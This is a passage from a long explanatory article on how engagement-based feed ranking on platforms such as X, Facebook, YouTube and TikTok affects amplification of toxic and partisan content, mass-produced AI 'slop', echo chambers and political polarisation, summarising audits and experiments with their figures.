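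Allegra Jacchia, who leads X's work on creator products, told Digiday that the new rules were meant to reward "quality over quantity". They should discourage copying. But payments still depend on views by verified users, according to The Next Web's *X shuts down revenue sharing on September 7*. An original post that insults someone can therefore still earn more than one that explains something, if it gets more of those views.

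*The Monetisation of Toxicity* (Bertaglia, Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2024) found that YouTube videos with more toxic comments had higher engagement but less monetisation. The researchers tracked monetisation using lists of links and keywords. This pattern may be because sponsors avoid controversial creators, or because creators with something to sell avoid controversy. However, some creators monetised extensively despite very toxic comments.

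### Mass-produced AI content

Generative AI has made it cheap to produce many posts and profit from the few that go viral. Suppose one video in 1,000 goes viral and earns $500, while the rest earn nothing. The average video then earns 50 cents. Someone who spends $20 on each video loses money, but someone who generates them for 5 cents each makes a profit of 45 cents per video. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes people using this strategy, which the technology news site 404 Media called "brute force attacking the algorithms".

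Critics call much of the result "slop". *Why Slop Matters* (2026) describes typical slop as superficially competent, made with little effort and easy to mass-produce. Its makers can post a thousand variations and the ranking will promote the ones that do well, so they don't need to learn what the feed rewards. When people like those posts, the feed recommends more like them, though *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) notes that some of the likes may come from bots.

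*After One-Click Video* (2026) uses a toy model to estimate how much good material mass-produced videos could displace. A platform first shows each new video to a small trial audience, so mass producers focus on the cover and the first three seconds, which affect the trial results, and neglect the rest. In the model, if the supply of new videos triples and all the added videos are slop that barely passes the trial, good videos make up only about 7% of those the platform promotes most. That is close to a worst case, since many mass-produced videos presumably fail the trial.

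YouTube updated its guidelines in July 2025 to better identify mass-produced and repetitive videos, and its chief executive, Neal Mohan, made managing slop a priority for 2026. TikTok is labelling more AI-generated videos automatically, and Pinterest has introduced tools to filter them. At the same time, TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram have been paying creators for AI-generated posts and building tools to make more.

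## What engagement ranking amplifies, and whether users want it

An angry feed may mean that people write a lot of angry posts, that the ranking favours them, or both. Amplification is only the ranking's part in this. It is the extra exposure a post gets compared with a stated baseline, usually a chronological feed:

amplification = (reach in the ranked feed ÷ reach in the baseline feed) − 1

How much a ranking algorithm amplifies a post depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose the ranked feed shows a joke to 30 of every 100 users. A chronological feed would have shown it to only 20, because its author posted it late at night, so its amplification against that baseline is 50%. If last year's ranking would have shown it to 40, its amplification against that ranking is −25%. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, argue that no baseline is neutral,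 because nobody can say how many people ought to see a particular post. They want researchers to name the baseline, count views instead of likes, and state the period covered, since in some experiments users have taken three to six months to adapt.

### Amplified compared with what?

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed, which provided an unusually good baseline for measuring the effects of ranking. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared that group with users of the ranked feed and found that ranking raised the reach of all the major parties they studied in seven countries. The main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing one in six of the seven countries, but individual politicians' gains had no detectable link with their party.

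Those two findings can both be true because politicians share audiences. Suppose ranking doubles the reach of each of four politicians, from 10 in every 100 users to 20. Two of them belong to one party and reach the same 10 users in chronological feeds but different users in ranked ones, so their party's reach rises from 10 to 40. The other two belong to another party and never reach the same users, so their party's reach rises from 20 to 40. The first party's amplification is 300% and the second's is 100%, although each politician's is 100%.

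A chronological feed also partly reflects past ranking, because people follow accounts the platform has shown them. *The Myth of the Algorithm*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a simulation of 100 accounts with similar interests, some of which got an undeserved boost in the ranking. Users had a 5% chance of following each account they saw. After 50 rounds, the boosted accounts had gained so many followers that they also did well in the chronological feed. If the ranking then gave them only a small boost, they appeared to get too little exposure compared with that feed, and even a very large boost looked like almost no amplification.

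Other audits use different baselines. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compared what partisan test accounts saw on X with what politically balanced ones saw. TikTok's For You feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared test accounts trained on Democratic videos with others trained on Republican ones. Because the baselines differ, percentages from these audits can't be compared with each other.

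A post's popularity is a poor guide to how much the ranking amplified it. A post may have a million likes because the ranking promoted it or because its author has a huge following. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, which covers US politicians' tweets from 2007 to 2019, acknowledges that without view counts researchers can't separate how people react to a post from how many people saw it.

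How much of a given kind of content users see also depends on how much of it is posted, so a feed can amplify rare content that still remains rare. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) compared French volunteers' feeds with everything the accounts they followed had posted. About 2.2% of those tweets were toxic, meaning that they contained insults, threats or obscenities. In the ranked feed the proportion was 49% higher, or about 3.3%.

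Engagement ranking can amplify one kind of unwelcome content while reducing another. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some Facebook users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. These users saw less uncivil content but more from untrustworthy sources. Facebook's ranking had therefore been amplifying uncivil posts and reducing those from untrustworthy sources, although the company was also taking temporary emergency measures against such sources around that election.

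### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) went further by asking people about the posts in their own feeds. The researchers preregistered the audit, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, which made it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

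In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 responses. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while hiding the page from them. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in a shuffled order. Because each person judged both sets of tweets, differences between people can't explain the results.

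The study's 2023 preprint, which has the same title, gives percentages that make the effects easier to picture.

| What participants reported | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets: author sounds angry | 18% | 26% | 0.47 |
| All tweets: reader feels angry | 15% | 20% | 0.27 |
| All tweets: hostile to the opposing political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 0.24 |
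| All tweets: reader wants more like it | 63% | 65% | 0.06 |
| Political tweets: author sounds angry | 52% | 62% | 0.75 |
| Political tweets: reader wants more like it | 60% | 56% | −0.18 |

The percentages for anger include any degree of anger, while the effects are measured on a five-point scale. The standard deviations measure how much people's chronological feeds differed, so an effect of 0.24 on hostility means about three more hostile tweets in every 100.

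Ranking also amplified partisanship by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets, the share that readers placed on the far left or far right rose from 12% to 18%. After reading tweets from the ranked feed, people felt worse about the opposing side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). They reported these feelings immediately after each tweet, so the effects may not have lasted.

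Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranked feed would leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers did feel happier, by 0.12, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. The results for anger, partisanship and hostility were much the same when the researchers replaced the participants' judgments of the tweets with those of GPT-4, a language model.

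The median tweet in the ranked feed had 744 likes, compared with 39 in the chronological one, but its author had fewer followers, so the ranking wasn't simply favoring famous accounts. News agencies lost the most exposure. Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds and 14 times in the ranked ones, probably because it posts so often. The gap might have been much smaller if the baseline had allowed one tweet per followed account.

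Twitter's ranking amplified its owner, Elon Musk, more than anyone else. His tweets appeared 151 times in the chronological feeds and 1,387 times in the ranked ones, where they made up about 8% of the tweets shown. The news site Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had changed its code to boost him, which he denied. The audit measured the ranking system as a whole, so its results may reflect more than engagement prediction.

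### Did users want the political tweets?

Users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. In the ranked feed, 22% of political tweets were unwanted, compared with 16% in the chronological feed. This gap is modest, and users still wanted more than half of the ranked feed's political tweets.

Anger may not be the only reason for the gap, since some participants may have been objecting to the other side's views and not to the tone. Among left-leaning participants, who made up about three quarters of the sample, ranking raised the share of political tweets that leaned right from 8% to 16%. For right-leaning participants, the share that leaned left was 21% in both feeds.

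Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by what people said they wanted. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. The effect on tweet authors' anger, relative to the chronological feed, was 0.11 standard deviations, down from 0.47 under engagement ranking. The share of hostile tweets fell from 11.6% to 9.3%, still above the chronological feed's 8.5%.

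But participants had mostly filtered out hostility towards themselves. Tweets hostile to the opposing side made up 34% of political tweets in the engagement ranking and 33% in the new one. The new feed also contained fewer tweets from the opposing side, so it could strengthen echo chambers. The two feeds did not differ significantly in their effect on how readers felt about either side. Another version of the new ranking took half a point off hostile tweets, using hostility as a tie-breaker. This reduced the share of political tweets hostile to the opposing side from 33% to 17% and satisfied stated preferences just as well.

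The test used only 20 tweets, about half of them picked by the engagement ranking. With millions of posts available, people might have chosen civil posts from the opposing side. The researchers also already had people's answers, while a real platform would have to predict most of them. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and the results cover two weeks in 2023.

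### Values that match the follow list but not the ranking

A more recent audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared posts with people's broader values. The researchers recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024 and asked how much each cared about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and security. They used a language model to identify those values in posts, then looked at which posts from followed accounts X promoted to the For You feed.

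A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (no overall relationship) to −1 (reversed). People's values had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed. The correlation with the values X amplified was −0.15. X tended to promote posts about following rules, security and tradition, and to demote posts about caring and concern for others.

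The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). Participants didn't notice the full extent of the mismatch. On average, both groups thought X amplified values somewhat like their own.

These correlations are far from −1, so X was not systematically showing people the opposite of what they believed in. They also cover only posts from followed accounts. Recommended posts from strangers, which made up about 37% of the feeds that Bouchaud and colleagues collected in 2023, could follow a different pattern.

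### Could angry replies be training the feed?

Epstein and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes partly from replies. For example, a user who cares about the environment might see a post mocking wind farms and reply angrily. X's model then predicts that this user will reply to similar posts. Predicted replies add a lot to a post's score, so the user sees more of these posts and replies to some, which reinforces the prediction.

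Engagement patterns fit this idea. People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, with correlations among Democrats of 0.25 for likes and 0.41 for reposts. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. If Republicans find more agreeable posts to reply to on X, the loop would affect them less.

However, the researchers had very little data to analyse, only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies across both parties. Epstein and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with the loop and say that future work must test it causally, with enough data to detect the effect. They didn't observe a user's reply changing what that user saw next.

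The weight of replies is also uncertain. The researchers cite the 2023 weights, but they collected their data in autumn 2024, when X was not publishing current ones. In early 2023, Bouchaud and colleagues found that tweets with the highest reply rates across Twitter appeared 97% less often than their share of posts would suggest. A high overall reply rate doesn't mean a particular user is likely to reply, but the finding is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that replies push posts up.

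The mismatch could also arise without angry replies. The amplification estimates appear to describe X's users as a group rather than each person's feed. If X favours widely popular posts, and those posts tend to express values more common among Republicans, Democrats will have a larger mismatch whatever they reply to. Epstein and colleagues did find that overall engagement on X fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. To separate the explanations, X could stop using replies to rank posts for a random group of users and see whether the mismatch shrinks.

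### What happens when toxic posts disappear

If people engage with posts they dislike, hiding those posts should reduce engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The users installed a browser extension that recorded their activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks, the extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group without telling them when the hiding began.

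The extension used a model to estimate what fraction of people would call a piece of text toxic, and hid any text that scored above 0.3. This removed 7% of posts, comments and replies, and cut the average toxicity of what the group saw by 73%.

Time on Facebook fell by 9%, or 1.3 minutes a day. Users saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. An index combining time, clicks, reactions and other measures across the three platforms fell by only 0.054 standard deviations, so overall engagement changed little. Users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing.

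People's own posts and comments changed more. Their average toxicity fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid users' own writing. As a rough comparison, dividing 30% by the 73% cut in exposure gives about 0.4, which is within the range that *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* reported. Toxic posts in a feed therefore seem to increase the supply of toxic posts as well as engagement.

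The experiment had no comparison group with 7% of harmless posts hidden, so some of the fall in engagement could have come from having less to read. The researchers doubt this, partly because another Facebook experiment reduced posts from like-minded sources without affecting time spent. The researchers also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people, in which those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, even though doing so took time and earned them nothing. This supports the idea that toxicity itself attracts clicks, perhaps because people are curious.

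### Which preference should count?

Economists often trust revealed preferences, what people's behaviour suggests they want, more than stated preferences, what people say they want. Survey respondents may give the answer that sounds respectable or that they think the researcher hopes for, and they give up nothing by doing so, whereas spending an evening on an app means giving up something else. By that standard, users like ranked feeds. In the Facebook and Instagram experiment by Guess and colleagues, people with the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average US user, according to a summary by the science news service Scimex. People with the chronological feed spent 37% more than the average user, or about a fifth less time than the ranked group.

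The opposing view is that much engagement is impulsive. Milli and colleagues cite researchers who argue that quick reactions, such as pausing on a post, reflect automatic biases that people wouldn't endorse if they stopped to think. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues give the example of a user who dislikes toxic posts but can't resist reading the comments. Showing this user more toxic posts would raise their engagement and leave them worse off. Time spent can't settle the dispute because, under either view, people would spend more time on a feed full of posts they find hard to ignore.

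Defenders of ranking by behaviour can reasonably reply that people's considered choices are biased too. When participants in the Twitter audit chose what they wanted, they kept the attacks on their opponents and dropped many of the opponents' posts. By contrast, Agan and colleagues, whose work Milli and colleagues discuss, had found that ranking by stated preferences on Facebook reduced people's bias towards their own race or religion. Political bias may be different because people are willing to stand by it. If so, a company that ranks by survey answers would be serving that bias rather than correcting an impulse.

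Critics of engagement ranking can answer that behaviour doesn't point to a single preference either. In Epstein and colleagues' data, the accounts people followed and the posts they reposted matched their values, while their replies mostly didn't. Somebody who follows gardeners but spends an hour arguing with a stranger about immigration has revealed two preferences. A platform that gives a reply ten times the weight of a like is choosing which preference counts for more. This seems the stronger argument because it holds even if surveys are unreliable.

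The two kinds of preference may also conflict less over a longer period. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. If people come back more often to a feed that reflects what they say they want, their answers contain information about future behaviour that today's clicks don't. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports similar evidence from an eight-week experiment on the social network Bluesky, in which users enjoyed the platform as much as before. But a company may lose advertising revenue in the short run, as the fall in ads on Facebook suggests.

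Researchers can also ask people to put a price on what they see, which makes them think about the choice before a post has caught their attention. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked survey participants how much money they would need to read similar posts in a future task. They found suggestive evidence that people wanted more to read a hateful post than a comparable neutral one. Swearing made no significant difference to the amount, and participants found the profane post more entertaining than a milder version. A filter that treats both hateful and profane posts as toxic would therefore remove some that people are happy to read.

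## Echo chambers and filter bubbles: does ranking narrow what people see?

When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed showed fewer posts from users' political opponents. Ranking by engagement could have the same effect even if users never say they want it. If someone mostly likes posts from political allies, the system tends to show them more of those posts, and as this repeats, the feed might come to contain little else.

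### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and polarisation

A filter bubble is the narrower range of content that personalised ranking produces. Eli Pariser popularised the term in a 2011 book about services such as Google and Facebook. An echo chamber is a setting where people mostly meet views like their own, whether through ranking or their own choices. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in 2007 that the internet would make echo chambers easier to build. Polarisation concerns people's attitudes rather than their feeds. It can mean that opinions move apart, or that each side comes to dislike the other more, which researchers call affective polarisation.

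Somebody who follows only political allies and reads their posts in a chronological feed is in an echo chamber but not a filter bubble, because no ranking has narrowed what they see. Somebody whose feed fills up with insults from opponents, perhaps because they keep replying, is not in an echo chamber, but they are in a filter bubble if the insults have crowded out other subjects, and they may well end up hating the other side. Two neighbours who read the same balanced newspaper and loathe each other's party are polarised without being in an echo chamber or a filter bubble.

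The popular argument links all three. De Pasquale and colleagues give a short version, in which recommenders keep promoting what users already like, narrow the information they see, and so encourage echo chambers and polarisation. To blame ranking for polarisation in this way, one has to accept three premises:

1. Ranking narrows what people see.
2. Narrower exposure changes their attitudes.
3. Ranking is responsible for this, and not the users' own choices.

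Researchers can use records of what people see to test whether ranking narrows exposure and to estimate how much of the narrowing comes from users themselves, but the records don't show whether anyone's attitudes changed.

### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) tracked who shared news stories and who clicked on them. The researchers, who worked for Facebook, used data from July 2014 to January 2015 on 10.1 million US users who stated a political affiliation. They classified each story by the average politics of the people who shared it. A story was "cross-cutting" for a liberal if mainly conservatives shared it, and for a conservative if mainly liberals did.

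| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share of stories from random users | about 45% | about 40% |
| Cross-cutting share of stories from friends | 24% | 35% |
| Relative reduction from ranking | 8% | 5% |
| Relative reduction from users' clicks | 6% | 17% |

The last two rows compare cross-cutting stories with agreeable ones. After ranking, for example, a liberal was 8% less likely to see a given cross-cutting story from a friend than an agreeable one. If all the other stories were agreeable, that would cut the cross-cutting share from 24% to about 22.5%. The difference between random users and friends was much larger.

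Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure more than algorithms did. For liberals, however, ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicking, so the conclusion holds for them only if choosing friends counts as an individual choice. Messing later acknowledged in a blog post, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), that the original claim had ignored Facebook's role in suggesting friends. If those suggestions favoured like-minded people, some of the narrowing that the study attributed to friendship also came from an algorithm.

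### The argument over Facebook in 2020

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, repeated the analysis with aggregated data on 208 million US users around the 2020 election. They compared the political news that people could have seen, what they saw after ranking, and what they clicked on, liked or shared. At each stage they measured segregation, meaning how little the liberal and conservative audiences overlapped.

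The segregation index measures how far conservatives and liberals see news from different websites. If the average conservative sees news from websites whose audience is 70% conservative, and the average liberal sees news from websites whose audience is 35% conservative, the index is 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35. It would be 0 if both groups saw the same websites and 1 if they had none in common. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) puts the actual index for what people saw at around 0.35. González-Bailón and colleagues reported that segregation was higher in the news people saw than in the news they could have seen, and higher still in the news they engaged with. They also found a large set of news sources that only conservatives used, with no liberal equivalent.

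Messing disputed the part about ranking in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter to the journal. The increase in segregation after ranking appeared when the researchers counted by website but not when they counted by individual page. The two counts can differ because some websites carry material for both sides. If YouTube hosted only two videos, one seen only by liberals and the other only by conservatives, the index would be 0 by website and 1 by video. Messing suggested that Facebook's ranking might disfavour links to such mixed sites, which would raise segregation by website even if individual stories were no more segregated than before.

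In their reply, González-Bailón and Lazer pointed out that the overall figure combined opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation for pages shared by individual users and by organisations, but greatly reduced it for those shared in Facebook groups. They added that the cluster of stories with almost entirely conservative audiences grew after ranking, whichever way they counted. Messing has the better case on the average, since a count by website misses differences between stories on the same site, but ranking could still have had effects that cancel out in an average of zero.

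In an experiment, Guess and colleagues moved some Facebook users to a chronological feed. Iyer reports that like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of the content in the ranked feed and 48.1% in the chronological one, while sources from the other side supplied 20.7% and 18.7%. Ranking therefore increased the share from both and reduced the share from sources in between, but the ratio of like-minded to opposing content was about 2.6 to 1 in each feed. Messing notes that for political posts alone, ranking reduced exposure to like-minded sources.

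Facebook's users saw mostly content from their own side, but removing the ranking hardly changed the balance. That fits an echo chamber made mainly of friends, pages and groups better than it fits a filter bubble. The result comes from a feed that drew largely on accounts people had chosen, which is less true of Facebook now.

### Followed accounts and strangers on Twitter

Twitter's ranking narrowed the political range of what some people saw. Bouchaud and colleagues audited the feeds of 463 French volunteers. For left and centre-left volunteers, ranking raised exposure to like-minded accounts by 21% and cut exposure to right-leaning accounts by 31%. For centre-right volunteers, it cut exposure to like-minded accounts by 24% and favoured accounts further to the right. The centre-right result is less certain because that group had only 33 volunteers.

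The system also favoured accounts in the volunteer's own online community. When the researchers divided Twitter into 352 small communities, tweets from a volunteer's own community appeared twice as often as expected from their share of posts. But the political leanings of recommended strangers had a 32% higher variance than those of followed accounts. A feed can therefore narrow the selection from followed accounts while adding a wider range of other people, so an audit needs to cover both sources.

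### Separating the viewer from the recommender on YouTube

Someone who watches many far-right videos on YouTube may have found them through recommendations or despite them. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) separated these possibilities with automated accounts that copied the viewing histories of real people from a panel of US desktop users. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same viewing data for each.

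One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. Another always played the top video in the sidebar, a third picked at random from the sidebar's top 30, and a fourth picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage. The researchers did this for 125 histories and deliberately included many with far-right viewing, although such histories made up only 1.12% of those in the panel.

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The gap was widest for the people who watched the most far-right material, and the accounts didn't move towards more extreme videos over time. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to a moderate person's viewing. After about 30 moderate videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

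This is good evidence that blindly following YouTube's recommendations did not, on average, pull people to the far right. It doesn't show what they would have watched without recommendations. Suppose three of 30 sidebar videos are far-right and a viewer always picks one of those. Everything the viewer watches is far-right, while an account that picks at random watches far-right videos 10% of the time, so the sidebar seems to have a moderating effect. Yet the viewer found all of those videos in the sidebar. Earlier recommendations may also have shaped the viewer's tastes.

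The results cover YouTube after 2019, when it changed its algorithm to reduce what it calls borderline content, and they exclude viewing on phones. Older claims that YouTube radicalised its viewers could have been right at the time. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say testing this would require recreating the old system.

### How quickly TikTok learns an interest

TikTok's ranking has more control over what people see than YouTube's, because the For You feed just plays the next video, while YouTube viewers usually choose from a list. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from summer 2024 with 42 automated accounts, each assigned an interest in gaming, food or both. The researchers used a language model to judge from each video's description and hashtags whether it matched the account's interest. The accounts liked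 and rewatched matching videos and followed their creators, and they skipped other videos after 5% to 10% of the running time.

TikTok usually identified an account's interest within 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of viewing. Over roughly a week, gaming made up 67% of what the gaming accounts saw, and food made up 52% of what the food accounts saw. By comparison, food made up about 3% of the videos shown to several of the gaming accounts. The accounts that saw the most of their own interest also came across the fewest new hashtags. This is consistent with a narrowing feed, though some of it is unsurprising because gaming videos tend to share hashtags. Between a third and a half of the videos still had nothing to do with the account's interest.

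A newer audit suggests that the topic matters a great deal. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. They used 32 of them to search for a divisive topic and watch, like and bookmark 25 videos from one side of it. For the next 15 days, they did the same with any matching video in the For You feed, and with any cooking video.

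| Subject | Videos on it shown to eight accounts over 15 days |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat-earth theory | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

In the politics feeds, videos on the accounts' interests soon reached 60% to 80% of the total, with cooking at about a quarter. In the other feeds, cooking eventually took over. The accounts that began with climate change, for example, still ended up with a narrow feed of cooking videos. Vaccination hashtags were about as popular as political ones, so a shortage of videos doesn't fully explain the difference between the feeds. TikTok may be holding back subjects that attract misinformation.

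Accounts that started on one side of US politics mostly saw content from that side, as expected if ranking creates filter bubbles. For four other accounts that engaged equally with both sides, the share of political videos that leaned left rose from about 85% to about 90%, possibly because of what was in the news.

Ibrahim and colleagues found a tilt in the other direction during the 2024 election campaign. In 323 experiments, accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.5% more content from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more from the other side, most of it attacking Democrats. A real user with one of those Democratic accounts would have seen something closer to a feed full of hostile opponents than to an echo chamber.

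### What automated accounts get wrong

Automated accounts behave far more consistently than people do. Baumann's accounts responded to every matching video in the same three ways, while real users watch things by accident, get bored, hand the phone to a child and develop new interests. A recommendation system is likely to narrow the feed quickly when it gets such clear signals, so these audits probably overstate how far it narrows for most people.

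Tests with new accounts can also understate how much ranking narrows a feed. Platforms may show new accounts a wider mix while learning what the user likes, and a test of a week or two can't capture years of use. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests and found that many results were hard to reproduce and soon out of date. In its own tests, accounts that liked videos got a varied feed at first and a much more personalised one after about 1,000 videos.

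Data from real users avoid some of these problems. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used viewing histories that 347 people had obtained from TikTok under European privacy law and donated to researchers. They counted a video as personalised if it had a suitable link to the user's earlier activity, such as sharing a hashtag with a video the user had recently liked. By this measure, 30% to 50% of a user's first 1,000 videos were personalised. The figure isn't directly comparable with Baumann's 52% to 67%, because a shared hashtag is a different test from a shared subject, but it gives no sign that feeds narrow completely.

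*PersonaAct* (2026) uses automated accounts that imitate the habits of particular people on the Chinese apps Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou. On Bilibili, the range of subjects narrowed as the accounts kept watching. How easily an account could get out of a narrow feed depended on both the app and the person it was imitating.

### Averages and the people they hide

If 99 of 100 users see no change in their feeds, but the share of extreme videos in the last user's feed rises from 10% to 90%, the average share rises by less than one percentage point. Researchers could easily miss or dismiss such a small increase. YouTube has more than 250 million US users, so even one in a thousand would be more than 250,000 people.

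Iyer describes a study of active adult Facebook users in the US in 2020, in which 20.6% got more than three quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources. The researchers described "extreme echo chamber patterns" as uncommon, but one user in five is still tens of millions of people. The figure doesn't measure how much of this was due to ranking.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues partly addressed the problem by oversampling heavy viewers of far-right videos, and found the strongest moderating effect among them. That result is still an average, so some of those viewers may have had a different experience. People newly interested in extreme material might also react differently from those who already watched a lot of it.

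### Narrow feeds about depression or dieting

Most of this research is about politics, but a feed can also narrow around a subject with no opposing sides. When The Wall Street Journal tested TikTok in 2021, some of its automated accounts lingered on videos about depression. According to Vombatkere and colleagues' summary of the investigation, this often led to a "rabbit hole" of similar material. Since watching for longer is enough to steer the feed, a person who can't look away from something upsetting might get more of it without wanting it.

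The same process could affect somebody recovering from an eating disorder who pauses on dieting videos, or a teenager who stops at a post about self-harm. Baumann's and Pecher's teams didn't test those topics. Their results also varied by topic, since TikTok quickly filled feeds with gaming videos but let those about vaccination and climate change gradually disappear. If it holds back self-harm videos in the same way, a test with gaming videos would overstate the danger. Dieting videos may be harder to hold back, because a filter has to distinguish harmful ones from ordinary recipes and exercise routines.

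Evidence on young users is also mixed. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites an experiment on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram in which accounts registered to 13-year-olds encountered harmful content more often and sooner than those registered to older users. Pecher and colleagues cite other work that found no difference between youth and adult accounts on TikTok.

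How much of one subject is too much also depends on the subject. A feed that is two thirds gaming is unlikely to hurt anyone. The median TikTok user watches about 90 videos a day, so at that rate a feed that was 10% dieting would show someone recovering from an eating disorder about nine dieting videos a day, even though it would look varied by the measures in these audits.

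## Does the feed change political attitudes?

The popular argument about filter bubbles also assumes that what people see in a feed changes what they think. Researchers can't test this with records of what people saw, so they have to change some people's feeds at random and ask them about politics afterwards.

Several teams have tested since 2020 whether changing the feed changes political attitudes, and their results seem to conflict. Changing how Facebook ranked posts for three months had no measurable effect on attitudes. Using X's ranked feed for seven weeks moved some people's opinions to the right. Seeing fewer hostile posts on X for about a week made people feel slightly warmer towards the other party.

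### How researchers measure affective polarisation

The usual tool is a survey question called a feeling thermometer. People rate each party, or its supporters, from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers subtract one rating from the other:

affective polarisation = rating of own party − rating of the other party

Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 30 has a gap of 45 degrees. The gap shrinks if that person comes to like the other party more, but also if they come to like their own party less, so some researchers report only the rating of the other party. Others add questions about social distance, such as how people would feel about having an opponent as a neighbour. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of question in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They put the average growth in affective polarisation in the US at about 0.6 degrees a year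 over the past few decades.

Researchers often use that trend to describe small effects. A change of 2 degrees sounds trivial, but it can sound large when described as "three years of polarisation". The comparison can also mislead because the national change has lasted for decades, while researchers may measure a change the day after an experiment ends.

Affective polarisation is separate from partisanship (which party someone identifies with) and from opinions on particular issues. A voter may come to worry more about immigration without changing party or disliking opponents more.

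### Three experiments on Facebook in 2020

Around the 2020 US election, Meta's researchers and a group of outside academics ran three experiments on Facebook's ranking. Each had about 23,000 participants and lasted about three months. In the first, Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed and ran a parallel test on Instagram. The second removed every reshared post from some users' feeds. The third, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), lowered the rank of everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics.

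The table compares each group with users who kept the ordinary ranked feed. In that feed, 53.7% of the content came from like-minded sources. The figures for the first two experiments come from the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) and from Iyer.

| | Chronological feed | No reshares | Fewer like-minded sources |
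|---|---|---|---|
| Share of content from like-minded sources | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | up 69% | down 31% | down 28% |
| Time on Facebook | down about 21% | down about 5% | no significant change |
| Affective polarisation | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |

The figure of 28% covers only sources that Facebook had identified as repeatedly posting misinformation, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two.

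Nyhan and colleagues changed the political balance of the feed the most. On a typical day, their participants saw 92 posts from like-minded sources instead of 143. The share of posts from opposing sources rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, while the share from sources in between rose more, from 25.6% to 35.9%. Participants partly offset the change by engaging more often with the like-minded posts they still saw and less often with the posts they saw from the other side.

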